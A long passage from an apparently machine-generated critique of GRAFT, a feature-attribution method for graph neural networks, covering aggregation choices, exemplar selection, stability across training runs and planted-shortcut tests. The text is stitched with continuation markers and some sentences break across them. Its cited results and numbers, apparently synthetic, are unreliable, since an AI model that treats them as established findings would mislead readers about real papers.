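| "theorem" | −6 | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | −1.67 | 1.29 | 3.00 | −0.67 |
| "learning" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.60 | −0.10 |

GRAFT's default ranking puts "theorem" first, ahead of "reward", although it mostly counts against the class. Confidence weighting ranks it last here, because the −6 comes from an exemplar that the model gives a low probability of belonging to the class. The contrastive profile also ranks it last, because the word scores higher in another class.

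Contrastive profiles help with a problem from the previous section, where a feature that added 3 to every logit got a high attribution for every class without changing any probability. Its contrastive score is 3 − 3 = 0. But a feature that adds 3 to one class's logit and subtracts 3 from all the others also scores 3 − 3 = 0, because the score compares absolute values, even though that feature could decide the prediction on its own. Subtracting signed averages would give it 3 − (−3) = 6. The contrastive profile alone is therefore not a reliable way to find shortcuts, and Sahoo and Mishra use it only for qualitative description, such as noting that "chromosome" and "fitness" are specific to Genetic Algorithms in Cora.

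### Importance without direction

"Theorem" ranked first because taking absolute values discards the direction of each attribution. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that importance and direction are separate properties, using a model that depends on the square of one variable. Large positive and large negative values of that variable both raise the output, so it can have the highest mean absolute attribution even though the best linear fit to the outputs gives it a slope of zero. They recommend reporting a direction next to each importance score.

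Averaging attributions before taking the absolute value, instead of after, helps only in some cases. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) compares the two orders. Averaging first gives less weight to features whose attributions have mixed signs. With that order, "theorem" scores 1.67 and drops below "reward". But a word with attributions of (−3, −3, −3) scores 3 either way and would top both rankings, even though it counts against the class every time.

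Ranking by the signed average would remove such words, but it would also remove evidence an auditor needs. A model that uses a word to rule out a class relies on it as much as one that uses it to rule the class in. Positive and negative attributions can also cancel out, so a surname with attributions of (4, −4, 0) averages zero although it moves two of the three predictions considerably.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports this kind of cancellation in images. Signed attributions located the main object better because background contributions varied in direction and cancelled out. However, the model did respond to some of the cancelled pixels. Shortcuts are often in the background, as with the grass around the cow, so this cancellation makes signed attributions worse for an audit.

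In other settings, even an average that keeps its signs can give the wrong direction. Anakok and colleagues tested signed averages on simulated networks, where they knew which variables raised or lowered connectivity. In a simple setting with 50 noise variables, the size of the averaged Integrated Gradients separated real effects from noise perfectly, but no variable with a negative effect got a negative score. This is probably because their variables took both positive and negative values, and a negative effect times a negative value is positive. Word features are 0 or 1, so the sign is easier to read. A positive attribution means that the word pushed the logit up, averaged over the path from the baseline.

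A good compromise is to rank features by absolute value and print the signed average next to it. This requires no new attributions, since the program has already computed the signed values. Averaging would still lose some detail. In tests on 100 sentences, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that each sentence's own attributions captured the direction of a feature's effect better than one global average did. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when only features active in the sentence were compared.

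Discarding the signs also invalidates Sahoo and Mishra's claim that the scores in $\mu_c$ sum to the average difference between the exemplars' logits and the baseline logits, a property they call aggregate completeness. Completeness holds for signed attributions, but $\mu_c$ averages absolute values. In the table, the signed attributions add up to −2.5 for exemplar A, 3.5 for B and 4.5 for C, so the logits rise by 1.83 on average, while the mean absolute scores add up to 5.83. The two totals agree only if no attribution is negative. Otherwise, the profile overstates how strongly the features support the class.

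In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by keeping the signs when they combine feature attributions into a score for each node. The node scores therefore still add up to the change in the output, and a negative score means the node is evidence against the class.

### Mean, median and maximum

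Sahoo and Mishra tested three ways of combining the exemplars' absolute attributions, using GCN models and five training seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The scores below are retained accuracy (Fid−).

| Dataset | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| CiteSeer | 0.673 | 0.358 | 0.595 |
| Wisconsin | 0.286 | 0.314 | 0.268 |

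The median does badly on the citation networks because most words are absent from most papers and get an attribution of zero there. With ten exemplars, any word that occurs in four or fewer has a median of zero, so many useful words are tied at the bottom. The maximum keeps these words but lets a single unusual exemplar put a word at the top. Its scores are still closer to the mean's than the median's are, so a few unusual exemplars do less damage than losing all the less common words. On Wisconsin, the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds.

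Confidence weighting brought modest gains. Sahoo and Mishra write that it raised Fid− by more than 0.005 on nine of the thirteen datasets, but their table shows seven. The largest gain was 0.050, on Coauthor-CS, and the only loss was 0.003, on CiteSeer. Fid− did not change to three decimal places on Squirrel and Actor. Since confidence weighting needs only probabilities that the model already produces, it looks like a better default than the plain mean, at least on homophilic graphs. Its drawback for audits is that it gives less weight to uncertain nodes, where a misleading feature may be counteracting the right evidence.

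### How well ten exemplars stand in for a class

Sahoo and Mishra don't average over every node because, they write, doing so would take a lot of computation and typical nodes would dominate the result. But they also offer a proof that GRAFT's profile is close to this full average, which they call the oracle profile. That aim conflicts with their second reason, since being close to the full average is not an advantage if typical nodes should count for less.

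The proof divides the class into cells, one per exemplar, so that each node belongs to the cell of its nearest exemplar. Let $r_k$ be the largest distance from any node to its nearest exemplar when there are $k$ exemplars. The proof assumes that nodes with similar embeddings have similar attributions. Formally, for some constant $L$, no feature's absolute attribution differs between two nodes by more than $L$ times the distance between their embeddings. Within a cell, the average attribution then differs from the exemplar's by at most $L \cdot r_k$. If all cells contain the same number of nodes, averaging the exemplars equally is the same as giving each cell its proper weight, so

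$$\|\mu_c - \mu_c^*\|_\infty \le L \cdot r_k$$

where $\mu_c^*$ is the average over all nodes and the left-hand side is the largest error for any feature. Farthest-point selection also guarantees that $r_k$ is at most twice the smallest value that any choice of $k$ exemplars could achieve.

Farthest-point selection does nothing to make the cells equal in size. In the example with embeddings from 0 to 28, the exemplar at 7 has a cell of six nodes, the one at 0 has three, and the one at 28 has only itself. Suppose a surname gets an attribution of 3 on the node at 28 and 0 on all the others. GRAFT's average over the three exemplars is 1, but the average over all ten nodes is 0.3, so the error is 0.7. The attribution changes by 3 over a gap of at least 19, so $L$ is 3/19. No node is more than 3 away from its nearest exemplar, so the bound is 3 × 3/19, or about 0.47, which is smaller than the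 actual error. If "reward" gets 0.8 on every node, GRAFT ranks the surname above it, although the full average is 0.8 for "reward" and only 0.3 for the surname.

A simple remedy is to weight each exemplar by the number of nodes in its cell. In the example, the weights would be 6/10, 3/10 and 1/10, and the surname would get exactly 0.3. The bound would then hold for cells of any size.

The assumption about similar attributions can also fail if GRAFT varies only the exemplar's own features, as in its formula. For example, suppose two papers are linked to each other and to nothing else. A GCN averages the same two sets of words for both, so their embeddings are identical. If only one paper contains "reward", the word can have a large attribution on that paper but must have zero on the other. The attributions then differ even though the distance between the embeddings is zero, so no value of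 $L$ satisfies the assumption. Adding up attributions over all nodes' features would solve this, because both papers would get the same scores.

Sahoo and Mishra tested the selection by comparing it with choosing ten exemplars at random. They used one GCN model per dataset, gradient times input for the attributions, and five random draws. They measured the similarity of the resulting profiles by Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no features in common.

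| Dataset | Overlap, farthest-point | Overlap, random | Fid−, farthest-point | Fid−, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| CiteSeer | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Wisconsin | 1.000 | 0.431 | 0.272 | 0.320 |

Sahoo and Mishra's main reason for using farthest-point selection is the perfect overlap between runs, but a deterministic procedure must give the same answer each time it is run on the same model. Saving the first random draw would make random selection just as reproducible. Random exemplars also retained slightly more accuracy on all three datasets. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to random selection averaging over more nodes, but both methods used ten. A more plausible reason is that random exemplars represent typical nodes in proportion to their number. With only one model per dataset, the differences are too small to be conclusive.

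Random draws from the same model overlap little. An overlap of $J$ between two lists of 20 corresponds to $40J/(1+J)$ shared features, so two draws share only about 6 of their 20 features on Cora and about 4 on CiteSeer. Ten nodes are evidently too few to identify the top 20 words of a class reliably. Farthest-point selection always returns the same ten nodes, which hides this uncertainty without reducing it. Sahoo and Mishra say that their results hold for 5, 10 and 20 exemplars, but the appendix they cite varies only the number of features.

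The full average would remove the uncertainty because it leaves no exemplars to choose. It is also practical on a small graph: at GRAFT's reported speed of 28 seconds for 70 exemplars, explaining all 2,708 papers in Cora would take about 18 minutes on one processor core. Comparing both selection methods with this average would show directly which one represents the class better, but the paper does not make that comparison.

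### Stability across training runs

Repeating the whole process with newly trained models is a harder test. Sahoo and Mishra trained each architecture with five seeds and averaged the Jaccard overlap over the ten possible pairs of runs:

$$J_c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{1 \le a < b \le 5} \frac{|P_a \cap P_b|}{|P_a \cup P_b|}$$

$P_a$ is the set of top 20 features for class $c$ in run $a$. The table gives the averages over classes for six of the thirteen datasets. The last column gives the agreement among the four architectures, which is explained below.

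| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN | Mean | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| CiteSeer | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Photo | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Squirrel | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Texas | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

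Most of these values are low. The mean of 0.13 for Coauthor-Physics means that two runs share about 4 or 5 of their 20 features. An auditor who retrained the model could get a mostly different list of features.

The overlap is still far above chance. Two random lists of 20 from the 8,415 features of Coauthor-Physics would share 400/8,415, or about 0.05 features on average. Jaccard overlap has no built-in correction for this, which is one of the properties of a good stability measure listed in *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022). *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) sets it beside the consistency index, which does include one:

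$$I_C = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Here two lists of $k$ features, out of $d$ in total, have $r$ in common. The index is 0 when the overlap equals what chance would produce and 1 when the lists are identical. It is about 0.23 for Coauthor-Physics, almost the same as the uncorrected share of common features. The correction matters more for PubMed, which has only 500 features, but even there it lowers the share just slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.28. Chance therefore explains little of the agreement that GRAFT finds.

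The best figure for a model that works well, 0.90 for Cora with GCN, is doubtful. Another table in the paper gives 1.000 for the same setting, which would mean that five separately trained models produced the same 20 words for each of the seven classes. When Sahoo and Mishra kept only ten features, the standard deviation of Fid− across the five Cora runs was 0.000, compared with 0.118 for CiteSeer. Independent runs rarely agree this closely, so some or all of the five may have used the same trained model. The paper also states that the seeds change the division of the data, which should change the ranking of words by how often they occur in the training nodes, yet it reports an overlap of exactly 1.00 for that ranking.

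High stability can also come from a model that has learned very little. Squirrel with GIN has an overlap of 1.00, which Sahoo and Mishra single out in their conclusion. But its top features alone retain an accuracy of 0.200, which is chance level for five classes, and removing them does not lower the accuracy. Photo with GIN has an overlap of 0.95 and retains 0.134, where chance for eight classes is 0.125. An overlap of exactly 1.00 could arise if every attribution were zero, because the sorting routine would then return the first 20 features in the file each time. This is a guess, since the paper does not list the attributions. Leaving out GIN lowers the mean overlap for Squirrel from 0.37 to 0.16.

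Low stability is just as hard to interpret, because two models trained on the same data may really use different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, changing one source of randomness at a time, and compared the top features of similarly accurate models that predicted the same class for the same input. The top features differed between models, and on tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap. They caution that different attributions do not prove that the models work differently inside.

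GRAFT's results can also vary between training runs because each newly trained model has new embeddings, so farthest-point selection may pick different exemplars. On Cora, changing the exemplars within a single GCN model gave an overlap of 0.19, about as low as the 0.21 to 0.33 between separately trained models of the other three architectures. The attribution methods differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the instability could come from the choice of exemplars rather than from what the models learned. Using the same exemplars for all five seeds would separate the two causes.

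Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend handling instability differently, by averaging the predictions of several models and explaining the combined model. For signed Integrated Gradients, this gives the same result as averaging the explanations, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The results can differ for absolute values. If a word gets +2 in one model and −2 in another, its mean absolute score is 2, but its score in the combined model is 0. Paillard and colleagues want to learn which variables matter in the world, such as proteins that predict a disease. An auditor usually checks one particular model, and averaging it with others could hide a shortcut that only this model uses.

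### Agreement between architectures

Sahoo and Mishra also counted how many features the profiles of different architectures have in common. Their consensus score for a class is the number of features that appear in the top 20 of at least three of the four architectures, divided by 20. In places the paper describes these as features shared by all four, which is a stricter condition than the one it computes. The score can also exceed 1. The four lists have 80 places in total, so up to 26 features could appear in three lists each, which would give a score of 1.3.

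Texas has the highest consensus, 0.53, or about 11 features per class. Squirrel has the lowest, 0.04, or less than one feature per class. Sahoo and Mishra conclude that the architectures find the same informative words in Texas, while on Squirrel they rely mainly on the graph's structure. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in ways that affect the score directly. Texas has 183 pages in five classes, about 37 per class, so ten exemplars make up more than a quarter of an average class, and different architectures will often pick some of the same pages. By contrast, an average class in Coauthor-Physics has nearly 6,900 nodes.

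On Squirrel, the profiles of two GCN runs that differ only in their seed share about 1.5 features out of 20, so little agreement with other architectures is possible. If the GIN profile comes from a model whose top features carry no information, a feature would usually have to appear in all three remaining lists to count. Sahoo and Mishra computed consensus for a single seed, so a different seed could change which features qualify.

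They advise interpreting explanations across several architectures to identify robust signals. This is useful for learning about a dataset, but it doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate features. If "toronto" predicts Neural Networks in the training data, all four architectures can learn to use it, and the word would add to their consensus just as "backpropagation" does.

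## Testing whether attribution reveals a planted shortcut

A profile that is stable and consistent across several architectures could still miss a shortcut. Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether it does, because nobody knows which shortcuts the models have learned. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding an artificial feature that correlates with one class. They then train a model on the altered data and check whether the explanation method ranks the feature highly. Sahoo and Mishra make this their primary test of GRAFT.

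### GRAFT's injection experiment

The planted feature, z, is 0 or 1 on every node. For a target class $c_0$ and a noise level $\sigma$,

$$P(z_v = 1 \mid y_v = c_0) = 1 - \sigma, \qquad P(z_v = 1 \mid y_v \neq c_0) = \sigma$$

At σ = 0.05, about 95% of the nodes in the target class and about 5% of all other nodes have z. Sahoo and Mishra train a new GNN on the altered data, run GRAFT, and count the shortcut as detected if z is among the top 20 features for the target class. They do this once for each of 11 dataset-architecture pairs.

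| Dataset | Rank of z, GCN | Rank of z, GAT | Other classes with z in their profile, GCN | Other classes with z in their profile, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | not tested | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| CiteSeer | 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| PubMed | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Actor | 2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Squirrel | 3 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The planted feature, z, ranked in the top three every time and first in nine of the 11 cases. Luck can't explain this, since a feature ranked at random among Cora's 1,434 would reach the top 20 only 1.4% of the time. On Cora with GCN, z also ranked first for each of the four target classes tested. But the test covers only six of the thirteen datasets and two of the four architectures. It also uses only one seed, so we can't tell how much the rank varies between training runs.

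In another series on Cora with GCN, Sahoo and Mishra raised σ in steps from 0.05 to 0.40. They report that z stayed in the top 20 throughout and that its rank worsened smoothly. At one step the rank improved from 2 to 1, but a difference of one place means little with one run per noise level. They also conclude that z reached the top three "across all settings", which is wrong because the ranks they list include a 5.

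### How informative the planted feature is

A feature can only be a tempting shortcut if it helps to predict the class. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, a paper with z would belong to the target class with probability

$$P(c_0 \mid z = 1) = \frac{(1-\sigma)\cdot\frac{1}{7}}{(1-\sigma)\cdot\frac{1}{7} + \sigma\cdot\frac{6}{7}} = \frac{1-\sigma}{1+5\sigma}$$

Without any information about z, the probability is 1/7, or 0.14.

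| σ | Share of all papers with z | Probability of the target class if z = 1 | Probability of the target class if z = 0 | Chance that at least one of ten random papers from another class has z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

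At σ = 0.05, z is a very strong clue, so a model would be expected to use it. At σ = 0.40, z raises the probability only from 0.14 to 0.20, so it is surprising that z still ranked in the top 20.

Part of the explanation may be that a GNN averages over neighbours and so also receives their values of z, which can make even a noisy z useful. Suppose linked papers always belonged to the same class, and a paper and its four neighbours all had z. At σ = 0.40, each of the five values is 1.5 times as likely in the target class as elsewhere. Together they are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely, which raises the probability of the target class to 7.6/(7.6 + 6), or 0.56. The real gain is smaller because only 81% of Cora's links join papers of the same class.

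On Squirrel, averaging has the opposite effect. The average node has about 76 neighbours, so in each round a GCN gives a node's own features only about 1/77 of the weight. The neighbours' classes are only weakly related to the node's own, so their average z is nearly useless. If the five classes are equally large, a node's own z implies the target class with probability 0.83, but a GCN can hardly use it.

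Sahoo and Mishra say that z ranked lower with GCN on Actor and Squirrel because features carry a weaker signal there overall. But if the other features are weaker, z should rank first more easily. A more likely reason, at least on Squirrel, is that the GCN made little use of z. If so, ranking z third is correct for a model that barely learned the shortcut, and the test can't distinguish this from a poor ranking for a model that learned it well.

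### Reliance or frequency

GRAFT's ranking also favours common features. If features are 0 or 1 and the program changes only the exemplar's own features, a feature gets an attribution only on exemplars that have it. Its score is then the share of exemplars that have it multiplied by its average absolute attribution on them.

For example, at σ = 0.40 about six of the ten target exemplars have z. If z changes the logit by 0.2 on each of them, its score is 0.12. A word that changes the logit by 1 but occurs in only one exemplar scores 0.10. So z ranks higher, even though its effect per occurrence is a fifth as large. It has this advantage over nearly every word in Cora, because most words are absent from most papers.

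Sahoo and Mishra's frequency baseline would also find z. It ranks the features of each class by their average value over the class's training nodes, which takes less than a second and doesn't use the model. The average of z in the target class is about 0.95 at σ = 0.05, so z would rank first or close to it.

Sahoo and Mishra introduce the experiment as a way to separate features the model relies on from features that are merely frequent. They later concede that z is frequent in the target class by design, so both methods would detect it. They reply that GRAFT's gradients also confirm that the GNN uses the feature.

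This reply is right in principle, because Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to a feature that the output does not depend on. But training rarely leaves a feature's weights at exactly zero, so nearly every feature that occurs in an exemplar will get some attribution. Evidence of reliance therefore depends on the size of the attribution, which has to be judged by comparison. Sahoo and Mishra could have extended their noise series to σ = 0.50, where half of all nodes have z and it does not predict the class. If z still ranked in the top 20 there, its rank at σ = 0.40 would be poor evidence of reliance.

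*When Features Beat Noise* (2025) describes a more systematic comparison for feature selection. The method adds several random features to a dataset and refits the model on many resampled versions of the data. Each time, it compares the importance of every real feature with the highest importance among the random ones. A statistical test then determines whether each real feature consistently scores higher. For GRAFT, the random features would have to be about as common as z, since rarer ones would score low for that reason alone.

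We can also measure a GNN's reliance on a planted feature without attributions. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for methods that compare the internal representations of networks, did this by adding a code for a class label to each node's features. In five versions of the training data, the code matched the correct label for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of nodes, and the remaining nodes got the code of a random label. *ReSi* then tested all the models on data with random codes. Accuracy was generally lower for models trained with more reliable codes.

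GraphSAGE appeared very sensitive to the shortcut, while the other GNNs appeared more robust, which shows that models can rely on the same planted shortcut to different degrees. *ReSi* suggests that this may be because their layers update a node's information differently. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbors', so a label code on the node remains easy to read. Given this sensitivity, it is unfortunate that Sahoo and Mishra's test omitted GraphSAGE.

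*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) reports an especially clear case of reliance on a shortcut. Its models classify images of digits that have been turned into graphs, with small patches of the image as nodes. In the training data, the colour of some patches correlates with the digit. The models do very well on similar test data, but their accuracy falls to near random when the colour is removed. Sahoo and Mishra report no such test of z, so readers can't compare z's rank with how much each model depended on it.

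### Why the feature appears in other classes' profiles

In all 11 cases, z appears in the profile of at least one other class, although Sahoo and Mishra write that this happens "in some cases". Overall, 29 of the 44 profiles for other classes (66%) contain z. Sahoo and Mishra explain this by saying that the model relies on z beyond the target class.

This is plausible because softmax compares the logits of all classes. A model can use z by raising the target's logit, lowering the others, or both. If z lowers the logit for Theory, z can still enter Theory's profile, because GRAFT discards the sign.

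A second explanation is that z is in the profile because of a few unusual exemplars. At σ = 0.05, only 5% of the nodes in other classes have z. If GRAFT draws ten of them at random, the chance that at least one has z is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. One such exemplar may be enough, because an attribution of −3 on it and 0 on the other nine gives z a score of 0.3, higher than the 0.25 for a word that changes the logit by 0.5 in half of the exemplars.

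The observed 66% is well above 40%, and farthest-point selection could explain the difference. Having z probably moves a node's embedding towards the target class and makes it an outlier in its own class, and farthest-point selection tends to pick outliers. Alternatively, the program may also count the neighbours' features, so an exemplar without z can still get an attribution for z.

Both explanations require the model to use z, since otherwise z would get no attribution even on exemplars that have it. They differ in whether z influences the model on many nodes of the other classes or only a few. Sahoo and Mishra observed that z enters other profiles more often as σ rises, which favours the second explanation. A higher σ makes z less informative, so the model should rely on it less, but it also makes z more common outside the target class. At σ = 0.20, the chance that at least one of ten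 random exemplars has z is already 0.89. Reporting how many exemplars have z, and the sign of its attribution on each, would largely settle which explanation is correct.

These extra appearances can mislead an auditor about which class the shortcut belongs to. Sahoo and Mishra say that the attribution was always highest in the target class, but they don't give the values. The appearances are also encouraging, because they suggest that GRAFT can find a feature that occurs on only 5% of a class's nodes if its effect is strong. A frequency count could easily rank such a feature too low for anyone to notice.

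Many real shortcuts are probably rare but predictive. For example, nearly every paper with a certain surname might belong to one class, even though only 5% of that class's papers contain the name. Sahoo and Mishra's test can't represent this case, because σ controls both how common z is in the target class and how rare it is elsewhere. Planting a feature on 5% of the target class and nowhere else would be a harder test. It would also be a fairer comparison with the frequency count, because attribution might find something that counting misses.

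### Verified reliance in image models

Adebayo and colleagues ran a more carefully controlled test on images. They added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class and trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise dog breeds.

Before looking at any explanations, they separated spurious models from normal ones using the spurious score from the first section, which measures how often adding the signal switches the prediction. A normal model had to score low for all three signals. The normal models are an important control because a good method should not report a shortcut in them.

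Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps of the attributions, in which each pixel has a score. They measured how alike two maps looked with the structural similarity index (SSIM). As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 indicates weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They defined three measures:

- **Known Spurious Signal Detection (K-SSD)** compares a spurious model's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value means that the method finds a signal the user already knows about.
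- **Cause-for-Concern (CCM)** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model for images without the signal. It represents a user who doesn't know the signal and has no images that contain it. A high value means that the spurious model's maps look normal, so the user has no reason to worry.
- **False Alarm (FAM)** compares the maps of a normal and a spurious model for images with the signal. A high value means that the method can suggest reliance where there is none. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

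They tested four attribution methods. The results for Integrated Gradients were:

| Signal and task | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, bone age | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Tag, knee arthritis | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Tag, dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Blur, bone age | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 | not given |
| Blur, knee arthritis | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 | not given |
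| Blur, dog breeds | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 | not given |

Integrated Gradients found the tag reasonably well but mostly missed the blur. Its false alarms are a bigger concern for audits, because on dog breeds its maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the model did not depend on it. The maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.79 for the spurious models and 0.77 for the normal models.

The tag can receive attribution in a normal model without violating the rule that an ignored feature gets zero, because the model can respond slightly to the tag even if the tag rarely changes the prediction. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the average gradient by the tag's distance from the baseline, which was usually a black image in these tests. A bright tag is far from black, so even a small gradient can produce a visible attribution. In a graph, z could similarly rank highly by having a small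 effect on many exemplars.

The cause-for-concern values are hard to interpret. For the tag they are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity, so the maps from the two kinds of model differed even without the tag in the image. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. They may well be right, because a difference only helps a user who knows what a normal map looks like and can see what is wrong with the shortcut model's map. But two normal models with different starting weights might also produce quite different maps, and without comparing such models we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the shortcut.

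### Users who do not know what to look for

To see how people use explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers had explicitly warned one group about possible spurious signals, but not the other.

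The participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a class responds to a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Influence functions show which training images most affected a prediction. The study did not include Integrated Gradients. The table gives the median ratings.

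| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should make people less willing to recommend a spurious model. Among participants who had no warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious models from 4 to 3. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, these participants became less confident in the models but did not reject them. With influence functions, they also gave the normal models a median rating of 3. Only participants who had the warning and used TCAV rejected the spurious models, with a median rating of 2.

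Even with the warning, people who used SmoothGrad gave the spurious models a median rating of 3. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions to check a specific suspicion about a visible signal. This involves choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output for the class associated with that signal. Users can't do this if they don't know what the signal is.

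### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures are hard to interpret and cannot be used to compare different kinds of explanation. They demonstrated the first problem with made-up attribution maps for a task with two simple shapes, where a stripe served as the shortcut. Ideal maps highlighted exactly what each model used, noisy maps were ideal maps with added noise, and random maps contained only noise.

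| Attribution maps | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

Random maps scored 0.965 on K-SSD, although they contain no information about the model. Scores on the measures from Adebayo and colleagues get slightly worse as the maps get worse, but a score of 0.965 alone would not show that the maps were useless.

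Cardozo and colleagues propose the Explainer Divergence Score, which replaces the human user with a classifier. For each signal, they train 100 spurious and 100 normal models with different starting weights. They train the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind produced each explanation. They then test it on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and guessing would give 0.5.

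The idea comes from information theory. With equally many explanations from both kinds of model, guessing has a loss of 1 bit. For a perfectly trained classifier, the loss would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\mathrm{normal}}, P_{\mathrm{spurious}})$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{normal}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{spurious}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if these distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for their loss to give a reliable estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

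The experiments tested real explanations on two datasets of simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image as the shortcut. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients. The last column covers only images that did not contain the shortcut and did not belong to the class associated with it.

| Dataset and signal | All images | Unaffected images from other classes |
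|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.590 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.610 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.984 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a spurious model, even from explanations of images that had nothing to do with the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these explanations that a person could have used. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about shortcuts, but often in a form people can't perceive.

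The classifier doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut, because it had learned from 70 models that relied on the same signal it was later tested on. The signal was new only to human viewers. An auditor with one model and no particular suspicion can't build such a training set. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues show that people fail to notice unknown shortcuts in explanations, and Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations still contain evidence of them.

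*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) found that explainers were inconsistent at recovering planted triggers. Triggers are small patterns of nodes and edges that an attacker adds to training graphs so that the model links them to a chosen label. In one example from the molecule dataset MUTAG, GNNExplainer kept all six of the trigger's edges. In an example from the DBLP dataset, it kept all the trigger's nodes but lost most of its edges. Two other explainers were similarly inconsistent. Combining seven measurements of the explanation process worked better than looking at the highlighted subgraph alone.

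### From images to named features

An unknown shortcut should in some ways be easier to find in a ranked list of words than in an image. To discover a hospital tag, a person has to pick an image that contains it and then notice it on the map. A class profile covers ten nodes at once and lists each important feature by name. If "toronto" ranks second, the auditor will see it without having thought to look for it.

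However, a shortcut in text can also be spread over many features, like the blur. Suppose one publisher adds the same standard passage to all its papers, and the model relies on 40 words from that passage. If each word gets an attribution of 0.05, their total is 2, which is more than the 1.5 for a single word like "reward". But none of the 40 words would rank near the top. Sahoo and Mishra planted a single feature, so their test doesn't cover such shortcuts.

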